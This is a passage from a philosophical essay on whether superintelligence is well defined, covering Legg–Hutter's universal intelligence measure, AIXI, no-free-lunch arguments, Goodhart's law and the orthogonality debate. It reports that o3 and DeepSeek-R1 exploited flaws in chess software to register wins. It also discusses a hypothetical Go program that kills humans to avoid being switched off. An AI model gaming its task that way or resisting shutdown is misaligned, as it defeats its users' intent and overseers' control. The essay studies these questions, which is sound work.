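| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.325 | 0.3625 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.5625 | 0.46875 |

A scores higher than B under the first weighting and lower under the second. A leads by 0.4 in chemistry and B leads by 0.4 in negotiation, so whichever is better at the task with the larger weight gets the higher total. Calling either one "really" more intelligent would give no information beyond the four scores.

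C leads A by 0.05 in chemistry and by 0.5 in negotiation, so with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ its total is higher by 0.05*w*₁ + 0.5*w*₂, which is positive for any positive weights. C's lead over B is 0.45*w*₁ + 0.1*w*₂, which is positive too. C *dominates* both, meaning it does at least as well on every task and better on at least one. If C were worse than A at even one task, an evaluator could put A ahead by giving that task nearly all the weight. All positive weightings therefore agree on the winner exactly when the winner dominates the others. Model X and Model Y would both rank C first, though they would give different sizes for its lead.

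A superintelligence defined by dominance over people needs no privileged weighting. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) uses the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's distinction between comparative concepts, such as "warmer than", and quantitative ones, such as "20 degrees". People could tell that one bath was warmer than another before anyone had a thermometer. Superintelligence defined this way likewise requires only a comparative concept of intelligence, while Alexandr Wang's "1000x smarter" requires a quantitative one.

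The drawback is that most pairs of systems become incomparable, as A and B are. Suppose two systems each have an even chance of being ahead on any task, independently of the other tasks. With two tasks, one system dominates the other half the time. With ten tasks this happens once in 512 comparisons, and with twenty, the number of subcategories in Humanity's First Exam, once in 524,288. Real abilities are correlated, so dominance is more common in practice, but it still becomes rarer as the list grows, because an added task can end a system's dominance but can't restore it once the system has lost on another task.

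*FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, contains an example. On one of its two sets of questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more accurate than people in every category. It answered 94.2% of questions about relations between objects correctly, compared with 87.2% for people, and 85.6% of questions about distances in centimetres, compared with 71.3%. On the other set, people beat every base model. Anyone who had seen only the first set would have said that the machine dominated people at spatial reasoning. (People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so even that comparison is only indicative.)

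Comparing general abilities also does not require strict dominance. People do not strictly dominate squirrels, because squirrels are better at remembering where acorns are buried, but hardly anyone would call the two species' general abilities incomparable. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, concedes that intelligence is not a single quantity, in animals or machines, but points out that people still far outclass chimpanzees.

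Bostrom's phrase "virtually all domains" allows a superintelligence to be worse than people in a few domains. Suppose a system is 0.4 ahead of people in ninety-nine domains and 0.4 behind in one. An evaluator could still rank people first, but only by giving that one domain more weight than the other ninety-nine combined. The relaxed definition therefore needs an assumption about weights, but a mild one that rules out only extreme weightings.

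*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Alexander, 2019) compares agents A and B without anyone choosing weights for the environments. It treats each environment as a voter that votes for whichever agent earns more reward in it. The candidates are "A is more intelligent", "B is more intelligent" and "they are equal". Suppose a unanimous vote must always carry, and the collective ranking of two candidates must depend only on how the voters rank those two. By Arrow's impossibility theorem, if there are finitely many voters and at least three candidates, any rule that meets both conditions makes one voter a dictator, so a single environment would settle every comparison. Alexander shows that this would be a bad test, because for any agent there is another that ignores its surroundings, replays the first agent's moves and earns the same reward in that environment.

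With infinitely many environments, mathematicians can prove that rules without a dictator exist but cannot write one down. Alexander also mentions that Arrow's theorem may not apply, because it assumes that voters may vote in any pattern, whereas the votes of environments constrain one another. A weighted total avoids the theorem more simply by counting how much each agent wins by, but it requires a weight for each environment.

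### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a principled way to choose the weights in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define the intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The symbol π stands for the agent's policy, the rule that determines its next action from everything it has seen and done so far. μ stands for an environment, including the rewards the agent receives. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and corresponds to the entries 0.9 and 0.2 in the table. Σ means that the formula adds up one term for every environment that a computer program could produce. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the final score.

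The weights come from K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. This is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment on a chosen computer, the *reference machine*. Each additional bit halves the weight. An environment with a ten-bit program has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/1,024, and one with a twenty-bit program has a weight of about one in a million. Simple environments therefore get the most weight, but every computable environment gets some, including those that have never interested anyone.

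Legg and Hutter justify these weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligent agent expects simple explanations to be right, and doing so raises its score on the measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Without the razor, the weights lose their justification and the formula becomes another Model X.

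Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can find K(μ) for every environment. It isn't always possible to rule out a shorter program. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a calculation can keep getting closer to the value without finishing, and adds that building a practical test from it is not straightforward.

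The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, which Hutter had described some years earlier. Υ is the average reward an agent can expect when it is placed in an environment drawn at random, with simpler environments more likely, and isn't told which one it is in. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by simplicity. After each observation, it discards the hypotheses that no longer fit and adjusts the probabilities of the others by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. It then chooses the action with the highest long-run reward, averaged over the remaining hypotheses. It explores only when the information is likely to bring more reward later than it gives up by exploring.

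AIXI does not do best in every environment. Genewein and colleagues note that a specialised algorithm may beat it on a particular set of tests, and that AIXI is guaranteed to overtake the specialist only as the set becomes broad enough. No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider every computable hypothesis, but programs can approximate it from below and improve with more computing power. The scale therefore has a top, but this does not settle whether performance on any particular task has a limit.

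Leike and Hutter point out that scoring very low on the scale is as hard as scoring very high, because an agent that reliably earned the least possible reward would need all of AIXI's skill. No agent can score exactly 0 or 1, since some environments give full reward whatever the agent does and others never give any.

### How much depends on the reference machine

K(μ), the length of the shortest program that describes the environment μ, depends on the reference machine. A chemistry laboratory can be described in very few bits on a machine that has a built-in command for one, but might need many bits on a different machine.

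The two weightings in the earlier example correspond to two reference machines. On the first machine, the laboratory has a one-bit description and the negotiation a three-bit description, so their weights are 2⁻¹ = 1/2 and 2⁻³ = 1/8. On the second, the negotiation has the one-bit description and the laboratory the three-bit one. A scores higher on the first machine and B on the second, although neither system has changed.

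The choice of machine can change the weights substantially because K(μ) is in an exponent. Computer scientists often regard the choice as unimportant, since any universal computer can imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed length, and changing machines therefore changes every K(μ) by at most a constant. A constant of a few hundred bits makes little difference to the length of a million-bit description, but even a small constant can have a large effect on the weights. In the example, each description changes by only two bits, yet the ratio of the weights goes from 4 to 1 in favour of chemistry to 4 to 1 against it.

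In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) found essentially no limit to how bad this problem can get. Hutter therefore co-authored both the measure and the strongest results against it. Their proofs use "universal mixtures", which are weighted blends of all computable environments, each with a positive weight. Every reference machine produces such a mixture.

The simplest result concerns an agent, such as AIXI, that is optimal for one mixture of environments. For any such agent and any small number ε, there is another mixture on which the agent scores at most ε, while the best possible score is at least 1 − ε. The proof uses an environment in which the agent's first move leads to no reward ever again, while any other first move leads to full reward forever. This environment gets a weight of 1 − ε, and all the others share the remaining ε. With ε at 0.001,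 the agent scores at most 0.001, while the best possible score is at least 0.999.

Leike and Hutter also proved the reverse. For any policy that a computer could carry out, even doing nothing, and any ε > 0, there is a mixture on which that policy scores within ε of the maximum.

This result relies on a so-called dogmatic prior, which can be built for any computable policy, however silly. The new mixture gives about half its weight to an environment that looks normal while the agent follows the policy but withholds all reward forever after the first deviation. As long as the expected reward from following the policy stays above ε, the policy's next move is the only optimal one, so AIXI built with this mixture follows it. AIXI never finds out whether deviating would really end all reward, because it would have to deviate to find out. The evidence it gathers therefore never corrects its starting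 assumption, and it can go on being wrong indefinitely. A machine that only predicts doesn't have this problem, since it sees the right answer after every guess, and a bad reference machine causes it only a limited number of extra mistakes.

If only a finite number of steps counts, there is even a mixture on which every policy is optimal. This mixture scrambles the agent's actions so thoroughly that nothing the agent does affects its rewards during those steps.

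These are proofs that bad reference machines exist. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines in them unnatural, and nobody would seriously propose to measure intelligence with a machine that devotes 99.9% of its weight to punishing one opening move. But there is no agreed definition of a natural machine, so the results are more than a warning against silly choices. Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine mathematically, by studying how easily universal machines imitate one another, but he proved that his method gives no answer. Requiring short interpreters doesn't help enough either, because a dogmatic machine with ε at 0.001 needs only ten extra bits to run any program written for the ordinary machine. Someone would also still have to choose the machine on which the interpreters must be short.

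Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory of intelligence". Once someone fixes the reference machine, every agent has a definite score, even if nobody can compute it, so the measure is free of contradiction. But it doesn't resolve Chilson and Schwitzgebel's problem of which plausible weighting is right, because it replaces a choice of weights with a choice of machine.

Dominance doesn't solve this problem for the full set of environments, even though C beats A and B on both machines. Leike and Hutter also proved that in any class containing all computable environments, every policy is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy dominates it. Suppose C dominates an agent that does nothing. There must be a first situation in which C acts and the other agent doesn't. Some computable environment leads both of them to that situation, then gives full reward forever to whoever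 does nothing and none to anyone else. C loses there, so it doesn't dominate. The same construction works for any agent and any rival. A superintelligence defined by dominance can therefore exist only relative to a restricted list of tasks.

### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready show that all algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, so any advantage an algorithm has on one class of problems is lost on the rest. This seems to undermine the idea that one agent can be generally more intelligent than another.

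A small example shows why. A program sees two binary digits and has to guess a third. Each of the four possible openings can continue in two ways, and the program's guess is right for exactly one of them. Whatever rule it follows, it is therefore right for four of the eight possible sequences. Repeating the last digit, switching to the other digit, and guessing as a careful statistician would all give the same score.

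The neuroscientist Erik Hoel used the theorem to argue against superintelligence in an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, first published in 2017. Hoel concedes that the theorem covers all possible problems, regardless of how likely they are, so he relies on a looser principle, that adapting a brain or a network to one job makes it worse at others. He compares superintelligence to a superorganism that is easy to define but impossible to make, one that would have to tolerate more heat than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Kevin Kelly makes the same point in The Technium with an engineering maxim: "You cannot optimize every dimension."

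The usual reply to the theorem is that our world is not a random draw from all possible worlds. If all sequences of digits were equally likely, the past would carry no information about the future and learning would be useless. In our world the sun keeps rising, dropped objects fall and most sentences have verbs. A program that exploits such regularities does better here than one that doesn't, and its losses occur in chaotic worlds unlike ours. Legg and Hutter's weights build in a similar assumption. A very short program can produce a thousand zeros in a row, while most sequences of a thousand digits have no program much shorter than themselves, so the orderly sequence gets an enormously larger weight. The theorem requires equal weights and so doesn't apply to Υ. But the unequal weights depend on the choice of reference machine, so that problem returns.

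Hoel's looser principle needs a different answer, because trade-offs exist in our world too. A reader commenting on the essay noted that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, despite the no-free-lunch theorems. There may well be a frontier at which any improvement in one ability weakens another, but people could be a long way inside it. If we add a specialist that scores 0.99 in chemistry and 0.1 in negotiation to the earlier example, C no longer has the best score in chemistry, but it still dominates A and B. Bostrom's definition compares a superintelligence with people, so a system can meet it even if some specialised machine beats it at each task.

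Whether one agent can in practice be good at many tasks at once is then an empirical question. Hoel supported his view with an experiment by the AI researcher Julian Togelius, in which no simple program did well across a range of computer games. In a note he later added to the essay, Hoel says he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible, but accepts that individual agents can now do very well at multiple tasks without switching between separate modules. He also expects to see general AI equivalent to a human within his lifetime.

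In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) agrees that Leike and Hutter's results make claims about the intelligence of software subjective, because the same program behaves differently on different interpreters. He gives all tasks equal weight because the environment has no preferences among goals. He then judges a learner by whether a rule it infers from some examples of a task works for the whole task, and argues that the least specific rule that fits the examples has the best chance. Some learners can therefore be better than others even though all tasks count equally. But the result holds only for a fixed "abstraction layer", roughly the finite vocabulary in which a particular body or computer can register the world. Changing the layer changes which tasks there are, so Bennett probably hasn't removed the dependence on a starting point.

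### Tasks of human interest

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, take a more relaxed view of the Legg–Hutter measure in their 2026 DeepMind paper. They say that their use of the score is "not literal". They use it to support the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, with AGI, ASI and finally AIXI along it, though they allow that a real system's abilities may be jagged. For anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad, they suggest restricting it to tasks of "current and future human interest". A hard restriction would exclude all other tasks, while a soft one would give them less weight, which amounts to choosing a different reference machine. They warn that the hard restriction would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees.

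Losing those guarantees seems acceptable when defining superintelligence, because the restriction removes exactly the environments that made dominance impossible. No one is interested in a world that gives endless rewards for doing nothing in one arbitrary situation, or in predicting digits that follow no pattern. One system can be ahead on every item in a list of tasks people do care about, such as proving theorems, designing proteins and negotiating contracts.

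The phrase "of human interest" does bring human goals back in, as the critics would expect, but only by determining which tasks are on the list, and so what "superintelligence" means. Human goals do not determine what the system itself is trying to achieve, or how well it does at a task once the task and its standard of success are fixed, though evaluators may disagree about the standard.

Athletics works the same way. People chose the decathlon's ten events and the tables that convert times and distances into points, but they did not choose how fast anyone runs. With other events or tables, some champions would have lost. But an athlete who beat every rival in all ten events would win under any table that gives more points for better performances. It would be strange to call that athlete's superiority only a matter of opinion because a committee picked the events, though a rival could fairly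 object that they leave out swimming.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel could accept most of this. They consider it anthropocentric to treat the human list as the standard for all intelligence, and they note that it would be unfair for a dolphin to judge us by our poor skills in its environment. But they also say that general intelligence is always relative to "the range of goals and environments of interest". A superintelligence by human standards might be unimpressive by a dolphin's. This limits the scope of the term "superintelligence" but doesn't make it meaningless.

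A human standard can even supply a unit, at least for one kind of task. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) built a test in which an AI system has to continue a sequence, and used a language model as the reference machine. One sequence begins with Italy, Slovenia, Croatia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, and Montenegro, following the pattern "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". A bare mathematical machine would need a very long program to express this pattern because it has no built-in geography, while a language model needs only a short instruction because it has absorbed a great deal of human culture. The difficulty of an item is the lowest score, in bits, of any instruction that leads the reference model to the right continuation. An instruction scores lower if the model assigns its wording a high probability, given the terms already shown, and the score also includes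 the logarithm of the number of steps the model takes.

Difficulty on this scale has a zero and a fixed unit, so one item can meaningfully be called twice as hard as another. A machine that tries instructions in order of cost must do about a thousand times as much searching to solve an item that is ten bits harder. A claim like "1000x" could therefore have a definite meaning here, though a less dramatic one than it suggests. The twelve models tested performed worse as estimated difficulty rose (rank correlation −0.79). Their ability scores also agreed fairly well with a general index of AI capability from the research organisation Epoch (correlation 0.76).

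This is good evidence that a human-based reference machine can produce a useful scale. However, it covers only the discovery of patterns in sequences, and a model could rank first at that and still miscount coffee mugs. The scale also depends on which reference machine is chosen, since a language model trained on another civilisation's records would find different sequences easy. Hernández-Orallo describes the choice as "fixing the representations to human culture", which at least makes the human standard explicit.

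The word "future" in Genewein and colleagues' phrase is harder to define. Nobody in 1900 was interested in designing proteins or writing software, so a list of tasks from then would have left out two on which people now judge AI. A system that dominates people on everything that interests them today could lose that position when they take up something new. To keep it, the system would have to learn the new activity at least as well as they do, so the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks must be on the list from the start.

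## Whether a machine's intelligence is limited by the goals of its users

Human interests help to settle which tasks count towards superintelligence. One could also argue that the people who build and use a machine limit how intelligent it can become, since all its goals come from them. Pinker's premise that goals have to be built in from outside seems to support this argument.

The idea that users' goals limit a machine's intelligence covers three claims, and someone can accept any one of them while rejecting the other two. The first is that a tool has no intelligence beyond that of its maker or user. The second is that a system without varied desires of its own will never become generally intelligent. The third is that any capability beyond what users can ask for or use is wasted.

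### Whether a tool only borrows its intelligence

Bruiger (2021), in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, holds that a tool shows only the "derived intelligence" of whoever designed it or uses it. The argument runs roughly as follows, with a last step that would turn it into a limit:

1. Intelligence belongs to agents, which act for their own purposes. The clearest examples are living things, which maintain themselves and whose ultimate goal is to go on existing.
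2. A tool has no purposes of its own. When people say that a program "has" a goal, the goal is really the programmer's.
3. Therefore the intelligence in a tool is really its programmer's or user's.
4. Therefore a tool cannot be more intelligent than they are.

Bruiger does not take the last step, and grants that a tool can automate a skill and so serve human goals better than unaided people could. But without that step, the argument sets no limit on a tool's intelligence.

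Chess programs show why the step fails. Stockfish, one of the strongest, has a rating of 3700 according to *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Every 400 points on chess's Elo scale multiplies the expected odds by ten, so Stockfish would be about a hundred-to-one favorite against Carlsen at his peak. Stockfish's programmers could not beat Carlsen or their own program.

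Older chess programs contained their programmers' knowledge of the game, written out as rules for judging a position. The makers of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, supplied the rules of chess and a method of learning from games against itself, but no strategy. It taught itself chess in four hours in 2017, and LLRX's *1500 Years Versus 4 Hours* (2025) credits it with learning more in that time than people had in fifteen centuries. Bruiger concedes in another essay, *The Value Alignment Problem* (2021), that the question of whose intelligence it is becomes "less clear" when a system programs or modifies itself.

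Stockfish can also do worse than its makers. The LessWrong post describes a blocked position in which White has extra pieces that can't achieve anything. A person sees at once that the game is a draw, but Stockfish judges the position less accurately. So the programmers' understanding of chess sets neither an upper nor a lower limit on the program's ability.

"Derived" describes where a tool's intelligence comes from, and perhaps who deserves the credit, but not how much intelligence the tool has. A pupil can owe everything to a teacher and still overtake her. If Bruiger insisted that Stockfish's strength belongs to its programmers, their intelligence would have risen by whatever the program adds, and would rise again with the next version. By that reasoning, a superintelligent tool would make its owners superintelligent.

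Bruiger questions whether a tool can have *general* intelligence at all. A universal tool would have to accept any goal and have none of its own. Bruiger suspects that this is a contradiction, because perhaps only agents are flexible enough to pursue any goal, and agents have interests that compete with ours.

### Whether generality needs desires

Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, give a more detailed argument that generality depends on desires. They start from a standard philosophical model in which action requires both beliefs and desires. They call a desire "productive" to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations. A rabbit's hunger is productive because, together with the belief that there is salad nearby, it produces a desire to eat that salad. AlphaZero's desire to get the pieces on a digital board into a winning position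 can only produce desires about that board. If AlphaZero had the more productive desire to win chess matches, it would try to persuade people to play.

Their argument has four steps:

1. An agent is general only to the extent that its desires are productive.
2. Experience can give an agent new beliefs, but new desires come only from desires it already has or from an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
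3. A desire cannot produce another that is more productive than itself.
4. Therefore a specialised machine cannot turn itself into a general agent.

For step 2, they point out that anyone can check the belief that it is raining by looking out of the window, but nothing outside can confirm a wish for rain. For step 3, they return to AlphaZero, whose desire to win can produce a desire to push a particular pawn, but never the reverse.

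Jebari and Lundborg argue against Bostrom's suggestion that agent-like behaviour might emerge spontaneously from a powerful search process, but they accept that people could build a general agent on purpose. They also distinguish generality from intelligence. On their account, a cat is very general but not superintelligent, while AlphaZero is superintelligent with regard to its one goal. So even if every step of their argument is right, it shows a limit on the range of things a machine pursues, not on how well it pursues them.

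Critics have objected to calling AlphaZero superintelligent in any sense. Jebari and Lundborg use the word for any machine that fulfils its specific instruction better than a human could. By that standard, a rock with the goal of doing nothing would be superintelligent, because humans eventually have to eat and so cannot do nothing forever. Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this result because an agent must achieve many different goals to score well on it.

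A more serious objection concerns how a machine gets its first desire. If desires came only from other desires, no machine could acquire its first one. Jebari and Lundborg therefore have to answer that an outside influence supplies it, but training is such an influence, and developers use it to make nearly all modern AI. A new neural network has random settings and no desires. An optimiser, the procedure that adjusts those settings after each attempt, changes the network until it behaves as if it wanted to win. With varied enough training, the same procedure might produce productive desires. Whether the machine acquired them "by itself" depends on whether the optimiser counts as part of the machine, which looks like an arbitrary choice.

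Their reply to an example from the physicist Max Tegmark has the same weakness. In Tegmark's game, a program steers a character that must rescue sheep and avoid a wolf, and Tegmark concludes that the program acquires a desire for self-preservation. Jebari and Lundborg respond that it has only learned one rewarded sequence of left, right, up and down moves, and would not avoid any other predator. That is probably right for a program trained in a single maze. But if a developer trained it in thousands of mazes with different predators, no fixed sequence would work, and training would favour something much closer to a general rule for avoiding predators.

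A machine could also be general even if all of Jebari and Lundborg's premises are true. Suppose its only desire is to do what the user asks. Together with the belief that the user wants a protein, this produces a desire to design one, and tomorrow it may produce a desire to draft a contract. Few desires are more productive by Jebari and Lundborg's definition. GPT-6 behaved somewhat like this when researchers moved it from one protein task to another by changing the prompt. Users can therefore supply the variety of desires that a general machine needs, although what it does then depends on what they think to ask for.

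### Capability that users cannot use

The claim about waste depends on two assumptions. The first is that a system works on the goals its users set, and the second is that each of those goals has a level of performance beyond which the user gains nothing. If both hold, more intelligence would be wasted in a system that already reaches that level on all its users' goals.

The second premise is true of goals that a system can fully meet. Once a calculator has added up a restaurant bill correctly, a cleverer one cannot improve on the answer. But the premise is false of open-ended goals, such as making a factory use less energy or finding treatments for more diseases, where each improvement is worth something, even if less than the last.

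It also fails for competitive goals, because the opponent determines how much capability is enough. In November 2020 the chess program Komodo beat the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura after starting two pawns down, as the LessWrong post mentions. Komodo was already stronger than anyone needed if they only wanted to beat people at chess. But Stockfish is stronger still, and that extra strength matters to someone playing against Komodo. Genewein and colleagues expect the same in cyber-defence, where cheaper and more widely available AI encourages both attackers and defenders to use far more of it. Neither side can settle on a fixed level of capability while the other is still improving.

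Some tasks do have a best possible performance, but that is a fact about the task and holds whoever sets it.

Users can also ask for results without knowing how to get them. A patient who asks for a cure doesn't need to know any biochemistry, as long as she can tell whether she is well. Still, a machine might be superb at things nobody has thought to request. It would have that capability even if no one used it, just as a car that never leaves a city centre can still do 120 miles an hour.

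Genewein and colleagues also argue that even if a system were so capable that people had no more thinking to contribute, it would still need people to get it to produce outputs that people find useful and worthwhile. This seems right, at least as long as people's wishes differ and change, and it means humans would be far from obsolete. But the argument concerns the output's value to us. A superintelligence that filled its memory with theorems nobody cared about would be of little use, though it might still be better at proving theorems than anyone alive.

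### Goals that nobody can state exactly

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that users can never fully tell a general-purpose AI what they want. To train a system, developers need an explicit mathematical objective, such as a score. But they want the system to have qualities such as truthfulness, fairness and helpfulness, and human preferences about these are vague, depend on context and don't settle unusual cases. Experiments also show that a single person's preferences are often inconsistent, in which case there may be no exact goal to write down.

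Training then adds more errors. The model can't represent every possible behaviour, it learns from a limited sample of situations, and training stops before it finds the best settings. The finished system's behaviour therefore differs a little from what the score rewards, in addition to the small gap between the score and the intention.

Maier and colleagues worry that a small gap can grow when a powerful process exploits it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If *G* is how good a model really is by the developer's standard and *M* is its score, the discrepancy is ξ = *M* − *G*. A model with an extremely high score must have a high *G*, a high ξ, or both. Which of them dominates depends largely on their "tails", meaning how often each takes extreme values. If *G* has the heavier tail, selecting for higher scores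 keeps improving the models, but if ξ does, the highest scores come mostly from error. The correlation between score and real quality can then fall to zero, or become negative so that further optimisation makes the models worse.

For example, suppose a company tests candidate programs and keeps the one with the highest score. Most scores are within five points of a program's true quality, on a scale of 100, but one program in 10,000 exploits a bug in the test that adds 1,000 points to its score. The company will pick such a program only about once in a thousand tries if it tests ten candidates, but almost every time if it runs the same test on 100,000.

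Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were told to win against a chess engine. Once the models had judged the engine too strong to beat by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the software to register a win. Checkmate has an exact definition, but the instruction to win didn't say that the models had to play legally, which the researchers took for granted.

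The argument that developers cannot specify a goal like "be helpful" exactly is convincing, but it is harder to know how much damage the inexactness does. The mathematical results cover particular families of probability distributions, and since nobody can write *G* down, nobody can measure its tail or the tail of the discrepancy. Maier and colleagues call the harmful case a "plausible default", which is a judgement about complicated goals, not a theorem. They conclude that developers should limit how hard they optimise such systems.

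None of this limits what a machine can do. A model has to be fairly capable to find a flaw in chess software, and a more capable one would presumably find more of them. But users cannot count on the extra capability to serve their own goals. This danger arises only if a system can get better at pursuing a goal without the goal getting better, which Bostrom's orthogonality thesis allows.

### The orthogonality thesis

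The thesis that intelligence and goals can vary independently concerns *final* goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, rather than *instrumental* goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. The standard example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to maximise the number of paperclips. If the thesis is true, a trivial goal does not limit a machine's intelligence. A user who wanted only paperclips might own a system that understood metallurgy, markets and people better than anyone alive.

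In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. He sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals so complicated that checking them would cripple the agent. He argues that highly intelligent agents *can exist* with more or less any other goal.

AIXI, the top scorer on Legg and Hutter's measure, pursues whatever reward signal someone gives it. No computer can run AIXI, so Armstrong imagines giving an AIXI-like agent the task of designing a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue some goal G. Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that for some G the agent would fail. They also have to say that a highly motivated human society with a million years to try would fail, and that no training or evolution could ever produce such a machine. Armstrong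 adds that they must also say the society could not achieve G by its own efforts. This last example is weaker than the others, because people who worked towards G for a reward would be treating it as a means.

Armstrong's argument makes a strong case that such agents are possible, but it doesn't show how likely they are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers too easily move from "very few pairings of high intelligence and goals are impossible" to "all pairings are about equally likely". The first claim is enough to address whether limited goals limit intelligence, while the second would need evidence about how developers train their systems.

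Bruiger rejects the thesis because he thinks an agent's only final goal is its own existence, while a tool has no goals at all. By this reasoning, Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would take over the internet to improve its chess only if some person had insanely told it to. Bruiger is right about Deep Blue, but he also admits that people sometimes pursue goals contrary to their survival, so the agents we know best are exceptions to his claim about agents.

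### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the usual case for regarding AI as a threat to human existence as an argument from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think each premise is true on a charitable reading, but that the two readings give "intelligence" different meanings, so the conclusion does not follow.

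In the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" means *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. In the premise about losing control, it means *general* intelligence, which is like ours but greater and includes the ability to question goals. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with an army general. The soldier may be very good at carrying out orders, but the problem to be solved stays the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

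Müller and Cannon then imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of DeepMind's Go program whose goal is to win at Go. Writers who worry about AI expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they seem to assume it would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that it is better to keep a promise than to break one. Müller and Cannon find this limit arbitrary. They see no reason why a program that can think beyond the game about its power supply would not also consider whether winning at Go is worth killing people.

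If they are right, enough intelligence of the general kind would rule out some goals for a machine, or at least make them unstable. That would be a limit on the machine's goals rather than on its intelligence, the reverse of the limit this section began with.

### Häggström's reply

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström answers that one sense of intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligence would be *able* to reflect on its goals, since people can, so the question is what it would conclude.

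An AI whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible might consider switching to the goal of preserving ecosystems. Until it switches, it would still judge the two goals by the number of paperclips each would produce, and by that criterion switching is nearly always a mistake. One exception is if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the first AI switched, and promised to make 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The first AI would then switch because doing so would result in more paperclips.

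Häggström treats the Go player in the same way, after separating two meanings of Müller and Cannon's word "accessible". A thought is accessible in the weak sense if the AI can consider whether it is true, and in the strong sense if the AI can also conclude that it is true. Every thought that people can consider is accessible to a superintelligence in the weak sense. But greater intelligence makes some thoughts less accessible in the strong sense, because an intelligent agent avoids believing what is false, such as that the moon is made of green cheese.

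A Go-playing AI might consider the thought that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the thought is false, and the AI rejects it *because* it is intelligent. If it means a lower balance of pleasure over suffering in the world, the AI may well agree with the thought and carry on regardless, since its goal is to win at Go. On this account, all of an agent's reasoning, including its reasoning about ethics, serves the goal it already has.

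This side of the argument about validity seems stronger to me, because a single kind of intelligence can include both understanding ethics and planning to take over a power station.

However, Häggström admits that the reply has a gap. It assumes that a final goal can stay fixed while the agent thinks about it, and Müller and Cannon deny something close to this.

The reply would fail if three things were true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström is sceptical but does not rule them out, and adds that an objective morality might favour human extinction.

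### Whether a superintelligence would have to become ethical

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, the philosopher Steve Petersen (2016) tries to reach a similar conclusion without assuming objective moral truths. He begins with the difficulty of specifying goals. Even "maximise paperclips" doesn't settle whether staples count, or whether a paperclip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if there is no paper left for it to hold. Nobody could program answers to every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

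Petersen proposes that a machine could learn its final goal by using coherence as the standard for correcting it. The machine would adjust its beliefs and possible goals until they fit together, and any of them could be revised. People seem to do this when they work out what they really want. The proposal responds to the objection that a final goal can't be learned, because any standard for correcting it would seem to be the real final goal.

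Coherence also has to extend over time. Petersen borrows the example of Hortense, who does not care about pain on any future Tuesday. To save a little on anaesthetic, she books painful surgery for a Tuesday. She knows she will be horrified then and try to cancel, so she hires thugs to drag her there. Her plan sets her against her future self, but a coherent planner has to cooperate with its future selves. Petersen argues that for software that can copy and divide itself, there is no sharp line between future selves and descendants, or between past selves and ancestors. The machine's ancestors in this sense include its human designers, whose goals are connected with other people's. A machine that made all these goals cohere with its own would be doing something very like ethical reasoning.

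The last step, from knowing other people's goals to sharing them, is the weakest. The philosopher Allan Gibbard described a perfectly coherent Caligula who seeks to maximise suffering. Petersen accepts that such a person seems possible, and his point about blurred identity does not obviously rule out such a person. A machine might study its designers to find out what they meant by "paperclip" and still give no weight to their wish to stay alive. Similarly, many people understand that natural selection shaped their desires because those desires led to offspring, and they use contraception anyway.

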